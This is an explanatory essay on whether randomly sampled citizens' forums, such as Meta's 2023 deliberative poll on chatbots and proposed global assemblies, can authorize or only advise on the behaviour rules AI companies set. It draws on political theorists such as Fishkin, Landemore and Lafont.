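# Whether sampled forums can authorize rules for AI systems used worldwide

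## What a sampled forum is, and what authorizing a rule means

A sampled forum is a group of ordinary people an organiser picks by lot or by statistical sampling to learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgment. The idea goes back to Athenian democracy and has gained ground again since the 2010s, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), which lists Irish forums on same-sex marriage and abortion and a French one on climate among the best-known cases. Technology companies now also use sampled forums to ask how their AI systems should behave. A company usually offers such a system in many countries under one set of rules, so the forum's members are a tiny fraction of the people the rules affect.

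Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, is a typical case. In October 2023 it put 38 proposals about chatbots to 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), cited the results the following April in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Majorities thought that a chatbot should be able to use a person's past conversations, and could be human-like, as long as the person knew. She wrote that such forums could inform Meta's long-term approach. The Stanford researchers who designed the event with Meta described it more grandly. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) wrote that the issues before the participants amounted to "the beginnings of a social contract".

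A social contract binds people who took no part in making it. The question is whether a sampled forum can give a rule that kind of authority over everyone the rule affects, or can only advise whoever already has the power to set it.

### The rules, and who sets them now

AI behaviour rules are the rules a developer sets for what its AI system does, refuses and discloses. The developer may publish them or apply them only through training. The 2023 forum considered rules on whether a chatbot may draw on a user's earlier conversations, whether a user may have a romance with it, and whether it should take its information from peer-reviewed science, global bodies such as the World Health Organization, or organisations in the user's own country.

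At present, company staff decide the rules for AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules that no user can override, such as the refusal to help build a bomb, from defaults that users can change, such as tone. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Its competitor Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, says "Anthropic decides" and objects that a team in San Francisco fixed the values of a product that operates in dozens of countries.

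Asking the public does not by itself change this. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI turned their rankings into proposed amendments, and its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The participants did not discuss anything with one another, so this was a survey, not a sampled forum.

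### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly work

A deliberative poll is a sampled forum of hundreds or thousands of people who answer the same survey before and after discussion. It reports their opinions and produces no joint text. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts over 150 such polls so far, in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

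Meta's 2023 forum followed this model. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people across the four countries, of whom about 5,500 were willing to take part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, to take the surveys without discussion. Of those invited, 39 per cent came. They received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with the arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend they met by video in small groups (Meta gives eight to ten as the usual size). Software ran the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when someone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in plenary sessions. Then everyone took the survey again, and YouGov weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country by age, gender and education.

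Fishkin and Luskin describe a method in which the sample is random and trained moderators lead the groups. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so the 2023 participants had volunteered first to answer surveys and then to give up a weekend. About one in eleven of the people YouGov interviewed took part. Weighting can correct for too many graduates or too few young people, but it cannot easily correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

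A citizens' assembly is smaller, meets for longer and agrees on joint recommendations. Kyi and colleagues describe the usual steps. The organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, and a second lottery fills 30 to 200 places from those who reply. This lottery is stratified, meaning that the organisers group volunteers by characteristics such as age, gender and social class and draw from each group so that the panel resembles the population. Politicians and people with a stake in the question may not be members. Members then learn about the subject from experts and interested parties, which can take a day or several months, and deliberate in small groups and all together under a neutral facilitator. A large assembly on an important question has about 100 members and takes about 20 days. Finally, the members write recommendations and often pass on only those with more than 75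 per cent support.

Snohomish County in Washington State held a small sampled forum on how its own government should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

The difference in output matters because it affects how much is left to the convenor, the body that pays for a forum, sets its question and receives its result. A deliberative poll gives the convenor a table of percentages, which may not yield a coherent rule. After discussion, 78 per cent of the Brazilian sample favoured limiting chatbots to friendly companionship and ruling out romance. In the same survey, 64 per cent favoured letting users interact with chatbots in any way they wished within the law. At least two in five must therefore have favoured both proposals, which are hard to combine. An assembly that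 had to write one text would have had to confront the conflict, but a poll leaves it to the convenor, who can also choose which percentage to quote. Broxmeyer wrote that agreement on the use of past conversations rose with deliberation, but in the tables of Chang and colleagues, support for that proposal rose in Spain and the United States and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. The version that gained support in all four countries, and ended with the most, also let users see and delete their history.

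### Five things a result might do

On romance, between 73 and 78 per cent of participants in each of the four countries ended up in favour of training chatbots to stick to companionship. If Meta then applied this as a rule everywhere, the forum's result could support the rule in five different ways.

The forum might *inform* Meta, which is the word Meta itself uses for what its forums do. Meta would then consider the percentages alongside usage data and legal advice, and could allow romance anyway without having to explain its decision to anyone.

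A forum might *recommend* the rule, meaning that as a body it tells the convenor what to do, and the convenor owes it at least an answer. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke of participants sharing recommendations when he announced the 2023 forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*. Strictly, though, a deliberative poll cannot make a recommendation, because its members never agree on a position as a group. A citizens' assembly can, and in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's proposals and reports on them to the government. Kyi and colleagues note that authorities who reject proposals may have to give their reasons.

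A sampled forum might *predict* what an informed public would think. This is the central claim for deliberative polling. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more opportunity to learn and engage. The claim is empirical and could be wrong, for instance if the volunteers differed from their neighbours or the briefing leaned one way. Chang and colleagues hold that their weighted results generalise to the population of each country. They also stress that they recruited the samples separately and that the event was four independent deliberations. It therefore yields four predictions, and none for Nigeria or India. Even a perfect prediction would describe what Brazilians would think after a weekend of study, which nearly all of them have not done.

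It might *confer approval*. Meta could then say that the public had accepted the rule because the forum had. Kyi and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for personal data, in which a "consent assembly" acts for the population it represents by granting or refusing a company's request to process data. The forum has approved a rule only if its refusal would have stopped Meta from adopting it. Meta does not mention such a veto in its account of its forums.

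Finally, the forum might *authorize* the rule, giving Meta the right to impose it on the people it governs. An adult in Kenya might want a romantic chatbot, think the rule patronising and have had no part in the forum. If the forum authorized the rule, she has a reason to accept it as binding even though she thinks it mistaken, much as a voter on the losing side has a reason to obey the law. The weaker relations don't give her that reason, because Meta could be well informed, follow good advice and be right about what she would think after a weekend of study, and still lack the right to decide for her.

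### Two senses of legitimacy

Her question is about legitimacy, a word with two senses that writers on AI often fail to distinguish. Power is legitimate in the normative sense when it is rightful, and in the sociological sense when the people subject to it believe it is rightful.

*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) mainly uses the sociological sense of legitimacy. Rose describes a crisis of legitimacy in which Americans have lost trust in the federal government and in technology executives, and he expects public participation to help restore that trust. In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, critics of Anthropic's constitution object that people should not mistake transparency for "institutional legitimacy". Their objection is normative, because even if everyone could read the rules and liked them, it would remain an open question whether the company had any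 right to make them.

Whether people believe a rule is legitimate and whether it is rightful are separate questions. A ban on chatbot romance might win wide acceptance because a company publicised its forum skilfully, and a court's judgment can be rightful even if most of the people it binds resent it. Opinion research can measure belief in legitimacy, but no survey can show that power is rightful. Greater legitimacy was a key goal of OpenAI's 2025 survey, and OpenAI worried that the automated steps in its method might not provide enough of it because people find them harder to interpret. That worry could concern either sense of legitimacy, and the remedy depends on which one OpenAI meant. Authorizing a rule means making it legitimate in the normative sense.

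### Authorization as a chain

On the ordinary understanding, a body has authority when someone entitled to decide hands it the decision, within limits, and can hold it to account. A criminal jury shows how this can work for people picked at random. Jurors are unelected, and the defendant may have no confidence in them, but their authority comes from a law passed by an elected legislature. That law lets them reach a verdict and do nothing else, and an appeal court can quash a conviction.

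Suppose that Meta had bound itself in 2023 to adopt whatever its sample favoured on romance. The sample's authority would have come from Meta, which could pass on only its own freedom to design its product within the law of each country. The Kenyan user would be no better placed than before. Meta could reply that she handed over the decision when she accepted its terms of service, but research on privacy notices suggests that this is weak authorization. Kyi and colleagues cite several studies in which people who clicked "agree" were neither informed nor felt in control. A forum also cannot give itself the missing authority by voting on who should decide. In November 2025, Meta asked 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for wearable devices. That was a sensible question, but the answer has only as much authority as those 550 people already had.

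A recent American proposal has more of the chain of authority in place. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three model constitutions. Federal contracts would go only to developers who adopt one of them. The government is entitled to set terms for what it buys, so it has authority to give the council. That authority has explicit limits, since members serve for two years, they select from submitted texts and may not draft their own, and later councils can amend or replace earlier choices. A federal centre for AI standards would monitor the results and could reconvene the council. The council's authority covers only federal purchasing, but Frazier expects private firms to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend its influence further. If developers sold the same models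 abroad, the council's choices would also affect people whose governments had given it no authority.

Some theorists deny that a sampled forum needs such a chain. They think a forum can represent people by resembling them, which political scientists call descriptive representation, without being chosen by them or answering to them. This dispute has produced three positions.

Defenders of strong forums hold that a good sample with time, information and independence can decide for the public. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues in this spirit for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Others hold that such a group can give excellent advice but cannot authorize anything, because the people outside it neither chose its members nor can remove them. A third camp thinks forums can do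 damage, because a convenor who picks the question and publicises the answer makes a matter look settled when people should still be free to dispute it.

They disagree about who belongs to the demos, the set of people entitled to a share in a decision. It might include everyone whose interests a rule affects (the all-affected principle) or only those whom the rule binds (the all-subjected principle). They also disagree about whether anyone alive today can decide for future people. And they draw different lessons from the Global Assembly of 2021, which tried to convene a citizens' assembly on climate for the whole world, and from what companies did after their forums reported.

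## The case that a good sample can decide for the public

The case for letting a sampled forum decide starts with a weakness of ordinary opinion polls. Most people have given most public questions little thought, so polls collect what *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll* (Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues, 2022) calls "top of the head" reactions. Open consultations have a different weakness, since anyone with a cause can flood them. During two wars and an economic crisis, the Americans who joined national online consultations gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling.

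Fishkin's remedy, the deliberative poll, picks participants at random, so that nobody can bring along a crowd of supporters, and gives them the information and discussion that the rest of the public lacks. In a 1991 book, which the journal Democracy quotes, he described such a poll as a model of the opinions people would hold if they had a better opportunity to weigh the issue. He returned to the idea in *When the People Speak* (2009). Applied to a rule for AI systems, the full argument for letting the sample decide has five lines:

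1. A rule for everyone should follow the public's considered judgment, meaning what people would think after hearing the facts and the arguments on each side.
2. If a random sample goes through that process, opinion in the sample will end up close to where opinion in the whole public would end up.
3. So if a clear majority of the sample favours a rule, the public would favour it too.
4. If the public would favour a rule under good conditions, the public has authorized it.
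5. So a clear majority of the sample authorizes the rule.

Evidence can count for or against most of what lines 1 to 3 claim, because they concern opinion. Line 4 concerns the right to rule, which better sampling or fairer briefing papers cannot establish. Fishkin does not seem to rely on line 4. In *Can deliberation cure the ills of democracy?*, Fishkin (2025) proposes reforms that would combine elections with deliberation and strengthen existing institutions rather than replace them. Critics such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont reject the step from "would agree" to "has authorized", so anyone who wants the forum itself to authorize rules has to defend that step or justify the forum's authority without it.

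### How many people it takes

A few hundred people can stand in for eight billion when the aim is to estimate opinion, though this is usually the first thing people doubt. Pollsters calculate the margin of error, the range around a result that should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people in the sample and p is the share who hold the opinion. The margin is widest when opinion divides evenly, with p at 0.5. A sample of 100 then has a margin of about 10 points either way, and a sample of 400 has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about 5 points, since halving the margin takes four times as many people.

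The usual formula for a random sample's margin of error does not include the size of the population. Size matters only when the sample is a noticeable share of the population, and then the estimate is slightly more precise. For example, 400 people from a town of 10,000 give a margin of 4.8 points instead of 4.9. A random 400 people from the whole world would be as good a guide to world opinion as a random 400 Belgians would be to Belgian opinion.

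Meta's 2023 forum had about 390 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points in each. The majorities of 73 to 78 per cent for limiting chatbots to companionship are still far above 50 per cent after allowing for that error. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes another Meta forum, held in October 2024 with around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants in each country again deliberated separately. With about 180 people per country, the margin is just over 7 points, so 55 per cent support in one country could easily be a minority view in its population.

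The formula also assumes that the people whom the organisers pick turn up. Christopher Achen, a political scientist, objected in a symposium on Landemore's work, which Mansbridge introduced, that most of them do not. He put refusals at 80 per cent for Iceland's forum and at well over 90 per cent in Canada and the Netherlands, and he found that the well educated took more than double their share of the seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. (Meta's one in eleven is in the same range.)

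Recruiting more people does not correct an unbalanced sample. Suppose that graduates are 30 per cent of a public and 60 per cent of a forum, and that 70 per cent of graduates but only 40 per cent of everyone else favour a rule. The rule then has 49 per cent support in the public and 58 per cent in the forum. If the organisers recruit ten times as many people in the same way, they will still get 58 per cent, with a smaller margin of error. A deliberative poll can correct the imbalance by weighting the answers, but an assembly's members have one vote each on a text, so its organisers must get the balance right when they fill the seats.

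In her reply to Achen, Landemore conceded that assemblies are not perfectly representative but denied that they are badly unrepresentative. She argued that quotas, payment and childcare bring in people who would otherwise refuse, and that elected parliaments resemble their voters much less. She is right about parliaments, but their authority doesn't depend on resemblance, because voters chose their members. The comparison therefore supports the forum's authority less than it seems to.

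British Columbia comes close to a test of line 3. A citizens' assembly there proposed a change that nearly passed a referendum. Achen argued that the first vote had received almost no publicity. Two later referendums on the same topic had more publicity and better-informed voters, and the proposal lost heavily. If the assembly had found out what the province would think on reflection, better information should have moved voters towards its proposal. A defender can fairly reply that a referendum campaign is nothing like the balanced conditions Fishkin has in mind, but this makes the prediction very hard to check, since hardly any whole population will ever meet those conditions.

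### Who is missing from a hundred seats

A random sample represents small groups much less reliably than the population as a whole. If a group makes up 1 per cent of humanity, about as many people as live in Germany, each draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that 100 draws all miss it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Kenya has about 0.7 per cent of the world's people, so a random sample of 100 would include no Kenyans about half the time.

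Leaving out 1 per cent of the public can shift an opinion estimate by about a point at most, well inside the 10-point margin of error for a sample of a hundred people. But it matters a great deal for what the forum's members hear. If the missing people speak a language that the chatbot handles badly, or belong to a religion that it keeps misdescribing, nobody in the room can explain from experience how a proposed rule would affect them, and the members may not think to ask.

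With 400 seats, the chance of having nobody from the minority falls below 2 per cent, and the average number of minority members is four. But participants do most of their talking in small groups. If there are forty groups of ten, four minority members will leave at least 36 groups with none. Four answers are also too few for the organisers to report what the minority thinks. Estimating its views to within 10 points takes about 100 of its members, which means a random sample of 10,000.

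Reserving seats is the obvious way to make sure small groups are represented. *How to constitute global citizens' forums* compares random selection with methods that aim for demographic diversity, for a range of viewpoints, or for the people a decision affects, and favours combining them. Farsan Ghassim of Oxford disagrees, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy: "Any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy." His worry makes sense if a forum's legitimacy comes from everyone having an equal chance of a seat, because someone has to decide which groups get extra seats. A deliberative poll can largely avoid this problem. It can recruit 50 people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the public, spread them across the discussions, and weight their answers to count for 1 per cent of the final result. An assembly could do the same only by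 giving its members unequal votes.

### Representation by lot

Landemore (2020), a political theorist at Yale, offers a way around line 4 in *Open Democracy*. She argues that a body chosen by lot represents the public in the way a parliament claims to, so its authority does not depend on predicting what everyone else would say. In an earlier essay, *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, she urged theorists to separate deliberation as a theory of legitimacy from elections as one way of putting democracy into practice. She argues that elections give power to people who stand out from the crowd, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance and produces a body with a wider range of experience. She would let such bodies make law, and would accept an elected executive under them.

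Ancient Athens is Landemore's main precedent. Daniela Cammack, who studies Greek political thought, confirmed in the same symposium that Athenians described the council of 500 and the large panels of judges, both filled by lottery, as acting "on behalf of" the whole community. But she pointed out that Athens also had an assembly, supreme over the council, which any citizen could attend. About a fifth of citizens attended a typical meeting. Because any citizen who wanted to take part could have done so, those who stayed at home were presumably content to leave the decision to others. Landemore calls this tacit majoritarianism. A lottery does not support the same inference, because nearly everyone who wants a seat will fail to get one.

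She can answer that a lottery spreads power over time, as one body replaces another. This was realistic in Athens, where the council had 15,000 places over thirty years for perhaps 30,000 citizens. A world assembly of 1,000 people, replaced every year, would have 30,000 places in the same period, or about one for every 200,000 adults. The accuracy of a sample does not depend on the size of the population, but each person's chance of ever serving shrinks in proportion to it. A world lottery would still treat people equally, but only by giving each of them the same, practically nonexistent chance of serving.

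Landemore does not hold that a lottery is enough. In her reply, she wrote that "moments of mass authorization via mass referenda are required" for the system as a whole to be legitimate, though she was unsure how often they should happen. Equality by Lot's *Landemore* (2021), a post on a blog about selection by lottery, had criticized her from the opposite side, complaining that she treats legitimacy as purely a matter of authorization and never argues that randomly chosen bodies would govern better.

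Landemore's modern examples include the popular vote that she thinks legitimacy requires. In Ireland, an assembly recommended changing the law on abortion, and voters then changed the constitution in a referendum. The philosopher Joshua Cohen observed that elected institutions had authorized all her cases, and Landemore agreed that no large modern democracy does without elections. Nobody can call a referendum of everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude, or of everyone those systems affect. A worldwide assembly on AI rules, which Landemore now favours, would therefore lack a popular vote.

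### A citizens' assembly for the world

*Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011), by Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz, is the best-known proposal for a global sampled forum. They accepted that decisions with worldwide effects lack democratic control, but proposed assemblies of ordinary people from all countries rather than the directly elected global parliament that other reformers wanted. Each assembly could advise on a single issue, alongside existing international bodies.

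Some of their reasons were diplomatic. Authoritarian governments could send citizens to an assembly without having to hold elections, and governments that guard their sovereignty would be less likely to see it as a rival to their own parliaments. They also expected many voters to use a global election to punish or reward their own government. They argued that a lottery mostly selects people who are not strong partisans and can therefore change their minds. Millar, in *Democracy in a Global Age?*, supports this point with Europolis, a deliberative poll of 348 people from the 27 countries then in the European Union. After three days on immigration and climate change, participants' opinions and voting intentions had shifted significantly, and the Greens gained most.

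Vlerick argues in *Towards Global Cooperation* (2020) that the most important reason to let sampled forums decide is that their members can take the long view. An elected delegate has to think about the next election and the people who sent her. She will resist a carbon tax that hurts them now, even if everyone, including her own voters, would be better off in thirty years. A person chosen by lottery has no seat to defend and no strong tie to her government. Vlerick notes that holding politicians to account, though good at home, is often harmful in global negotiations.

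This advantage also weakens the assembly's claim to authority. Its members can take the long view because nobody can instruct or remove them, but the power to do so is a large part of what normally links decision-makers to the people they decide for. The diplomatic reasons have a similar drawback, since an authoritarian government might accept the assembly precisely because it gives that government's subjects no vote. Vlerick expects the assembly's advice to acquire "teeth" as the assembly gains legitimacy, and expects that the assembly could then press governments to comply. That is a plausible prediction about what people will come to believe, but it does not explain why a government or company would be wrong to refuse.

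### Consent that nobody gave

The standard objection to line 4 is that hypothetical consent is not consent. Ronald Dworkin raised it against John Rawls's theory of the social contract in the 1970s. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation if she knew the facts, but he still has to ask her. If she is unconscious, he may act on what she would have wanted, because nobody can ask her and delay would harm her.

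A defender of forums could say that the world's public is more like the unconscious patient, because nobody can give eight billion people a weekend of briefings and AI companies will set some rule in the meantime. The comparison is only partly right. Unlike the patient, people who have not studied a question can still vote on it, complain about it or refuse to go along with it. The surgeon in an emergency also works under a law that permits what he does, and may have to justify it to a court or to the patient when she wakes up.

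The best reply is that no existing global institution has actual consent either. Millar mentions the World Trade Organization, which ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-fed beef. No European agreed to that ruling, and the public is connected to the trade judges only through treaties that governments signed. In a country without free elections, even that connection is mostly missing. National governments lack actual consent too, since nearly everyone is born under one and never asked. If authority required each person's actual agreement, almost no institution would have any. The requirement must therefore be too strict, and a critic cannot hold it against sampled forums alone.

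This reply defeats the demand for individual consent, but it leaves line 4 without support. The forum does not gain authority because other institutions also lack consent. The World Trade Organization's authority may come from the fact that states joined by a procedure they recognised and can leave, but a forum that Meta convenes has nothing comparable. The reply does support comparing the forum with the alternative. Somebody will decide whether chatbots may have romances with their users, and at present company staff do. Neither they nor a well-run sample would have the public's consent, but the sample would at least give weight to people in proportion to their numbers, and its members would have heard both sides. That is a good reason for a company to defer to the sample, although the company would still be the one imposing the rule.

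### AI agents that deliberate for people

The problems of sampling would largely disappear if everyone could take part, and AI systems might make something like that possible. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy question and then joins a text discussion with agents representing other people. Each agent posts one message per round under an alias. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion.

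The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, began with simulated people. When the agents wrote rules in free text, they agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions, so the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. In 5,947 of these discussions, an agent pulled the result closer to its person's preferences if its instructions were to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Across models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. A forum of such agents would not give people an equal say unless its designers removed these advantages.

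In one study, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order. In one they joined a discussion with four AI agents, in another an agent spoke for them, and in the third they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They rated these at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives 58 per cent when based on their direct comparison of the three, and 40 per cent when based on their ratings during the discussions. The direct discussion was also a poor substitute for a citizens' assembly, since no participant talked with another person.

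The study measured satisfaction, perceived fairness and changes of opinion, but did not test whether the agents reached the conclusions that the people they represented would have reached by deliberating. There is some reason to doubt that they did. Participants shifted their own budgets by 15.4 points on average after taking part directly, and by 13.9 after an agent had taken part for them. An agent that works from an interview starts with the person's existing opinion, whereas a deliberative poll is meant to find the opinion the person would have after deliberating.

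Agents may get much better at this. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built on language models predicted people's policy choices more accurately than their political orientation did. If every adult on earth had an agent that could predict without error what that person would think after a weekend of study, there would be no sampling error, no unwilling invitees and no missing minorities, and lines 2 and 3 of the argument would be secure. Line 4 would be as doubtful as before, because the predictions would show only what people would agree to.

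Agents could also bring authorization closer in a way that has little to do with accuracy. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting can appoint a proxy, tell him how to vote and replace him next year. If the Kenyan user could do the same with an agent, it would speak with her authority even when it argued badly. A mediocre agent she had appointed would do more for a rule's standing than a flawless simulation of her that Meta ran without her knowledge. She would also need grounds to accept the procedure that combines her agent's views with those of other agents. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80 per cent were at least moderately worried that bad actors would manipulate such a system.

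Agents could deliberate over confidential information that companies and governments cannot readily share. The researchers count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for authorization. If an agent accepts a rule because of facts that the person it represents is not allowed to see, she cannot tell whether the agent served her well and has no basis for keeping or dismissing it.

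## The case that forums can advise but not authorize

People outside a sampled forum cannot appoint or remove its members the way a shareholder can appoint or remove a proxy. Several political theorists therefore conclude that a forum can advise the people who make a rule but cannot authorize the rule. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri reaches much the same conclusion by a different route. He argues that a company's rules have no political community behind them that could be their author.

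### Resemblance and mandate

The first argument rests on Hanna Pitkin's distinction, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), between representing people by resembling them, which she calls descriptive representation, and representing them by being authorized to act for them or held to account afterwards. She pointed out that people can answer for their actions but not for their characteristics, so resembling the public does not make anyone accountable to it. A careful sample may accurately reflect the public's share of women, farmers and pensioners, but that does not explain what entitles its members to act for everyone else.

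The difference is clearest when someone objects to a decision. Suppose Meta had made the Brazilian sample's view on chatbot romance binding in Brazil. A Brazilian who disliked the resulting ban could not lobby the 390 or so people who chose it, or vote for their opponents, because the forum ended after a weekend and its members hold no office. If Brazil's congress had passed the same ban, she could do both.

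Elections admittedly give voters only crude control over officials. Hardly anyone would change their vote over chatbots, and a politician about to retire has little to fear from voters. Judges and central bankers make binding decisions without facing voters at all, but they act under laws that an elected legislature wrote and can rewrite. The mandate objection is therefore strong against a forum that a company sets up, and much weaker against one that a legislature sets up for a limited task, as it does with juries.

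Deliberative democracy is the theory that laws get their legitimacy from reasoned public discussion. In *Legitimacy Problems in Deliberative Democracy* (2003), John Parkinson examined the claim that a decision is legitimate if everyone subject to it has taken part in deliberating about it. This is impossible in a large society, so a few people have to deliberate for the others, who then need some reason to accept the outcome. Parkinson argued that statistical and electoral representation both have legitimate uses, but different ones. A health authority (he discussed a dispute over health policy in Leicester) can learn a great deal from a sample of residents, but the sample's resemblance to the city's population does not settle whether it may decide which services to cut.

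### What people outside the forum would have to accept

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argued that letting citizens' juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies make political decisions would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. Her objection applies even to forums backed by a legislature.

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens should be able to endorse the laws they must obey, for reasons that their fellow citizens have actually put to them. In a sampled forum, only a few hundred people hear those reasons, and many of them change their minds while everyone else goes on thinking as before. The members' opinions match the public's at the start, but the more the members learn, the further their conclusion may be from what the public believes.

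Fishkin would answer that people outside the forum would reach the same view if they had the same opportunity. Lafont can accept this about the public as a whole, but it does not tell any one person what she would have concluded, because the members still disagree at the end. After discussion, 78 per cent of the Brazilian sample wanted to keep chatbots to companionship, and 22 per cent did not say so. A Brazilian who was not there cannot know which group she would have joined unless she works through the arguments herself. If she has already thought hard about the question and wants the freedom to have a romance with a machine, she has good reason to place herself among the 22 per cent.

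If the forum's view is binding, the Brazilian has to defer to people she cannot influence, which Lafont calls blind deference. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blindness. The political sense, a lack of control, matters most for a rule's authority. A patient who takes her doctor's advice without reading the research lacks information, but she can stop taking the pills. A voter who follows her trade union's advice in a referendum may not have reflected much, but she still casts the vote. The Brazilian has no comparable option, however much she reads and thinks about chatbots.

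In the same essay, Lafont compared the idea that forum members are "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. In both cases, someone claims to speak for other people because they resemble them, without having to consult them. The comparison is harsh on forum members, who seldom claim this. It is fairer to the convenors and designers who make large claims for them, such as the researchers who saw the beginnings of a social contract in Meta's 2023 forum.

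Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati widened the attack in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). The most radical people they criticise want to replace elections with lotteries. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description, Lafont and Urbinati think the same outlook also inspires citizens' assemblies around the world. Lafont's case applies only in part to companies that run forums, since they do not propose to abolish elections and her claim is about a whole political system. In a 2015 article, whose abstract appears in Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), she directed it at the "generalized use" of such forums to shape public policy. Voters lose some of their control when a parliament hands a decision to a forum, but they lose nothing when Meta does, because the decision belonged to Meta's staff. A binding company forum need not do the damage that worries Lafont, but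 it would still leave people outside it with no control over the rule.

Some of her critics think people can defer to a forum without doing so blindly. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of the replies that shares her book's title, Mark Warren would hold many forums on different questions, so that people could follow the ones they cared about and knowingly trust the others. That is a sensible use of limited attention, but if someone has studied the forum on chatbots and distrusts it, a neighbour's trust in it gives them no reason to obey.

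Fishkin proposes a national holiday on which many forums discuss the same issue, so that more people take part. Ronald van Crombrugge draws on a case that combined citizens' petitions, an assembly, public consultation and debate in parliament. His model does the most to answer Lafont's objection, because people outside the assembly can start the process and elected politicians take part in it. But if parliament makes the final decision, the assembly only advises, which is the role Lafont would give it.

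### Uses that need no authority

Lafont accepts some unelected bodies. Her book defends courts that can strike down laws, partly because any citizen can bring a case and so make other citizens consider whether a law treats that citizen fairly. She wants forums to provoke public debate in a similar way, and describes three uses for them, which she calls contestatory, vigilant and anticipatory.

In a contestatory use, a minority draws on a forum's conclusions to challenge majority opinion. Suppose most people in a country want a chatbot to answer questions about migration using their government's sources, but a migrant community thinks those sources misdescribe it. A sampled forum hears both sides and moves towards the community's view. The community can then tell the majority that people much like them changed their minds, and can repeat the arguments that persuaded those people. The forum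 does not overrule anyone. If the majority hears this and still prefers the government's sources, the community has lost for now but can try again.

A vigilant use of a forum is aimed at those who hold power. In Meta's 2023 forum, the proposal on past conversations that ended with the most support also let users see and delete their history. If a company kept the histories but gave users no way to delete them, users, journalists and regulators could cite the forum and ask why the company had ignored what people concluded after hearing its side. They would not need to show that the forum had any authority over the company.

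Forums are also useful when a question is so new that the public has hardly formed a view. An example is whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, may sign a contract without asking her first. A forum that met before such agents were common could find out what worries people once they understand the question, which would give legislators and the wider public a place to start. For AI behaviour rules, this may be the most valuable of the three uses, because developers often have to write a rule before anyone outside the company has heard of the problem.

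All three uses work by persuading people, so the public has to hear about the forum and the reasons that moved its members. That favours citizens' assemblies that write down their reasons over deliberative polls. Persuasion also has limits, because a developer's rulebook covers hundreds of situations and the public will never debate most of them. Lafont can reply that people need to be able to challenge any rule, without having to discuss every one, but her uses then leave the developer in charge of whatever nobody challenges.

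### A rulebook with no community behind it

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, focuses on the people a forum is supposed to speak for rather than on its members. His *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) examines the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of principles that a model used in training to criticise and revise its own answers. He sees an advantage in written principles, since people can read and dispute them but cannot read a neural network, but he also finds a "political community deficit". Anthropic had drawn on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from DeepMind, and had humanity as a whole in mind. In Abiri's view, law has authority because the members of a particular community argue over it, revise it and come to see themselves as its authors. Humanity has no legislature or courts in which it could do that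 for Claude's principles.

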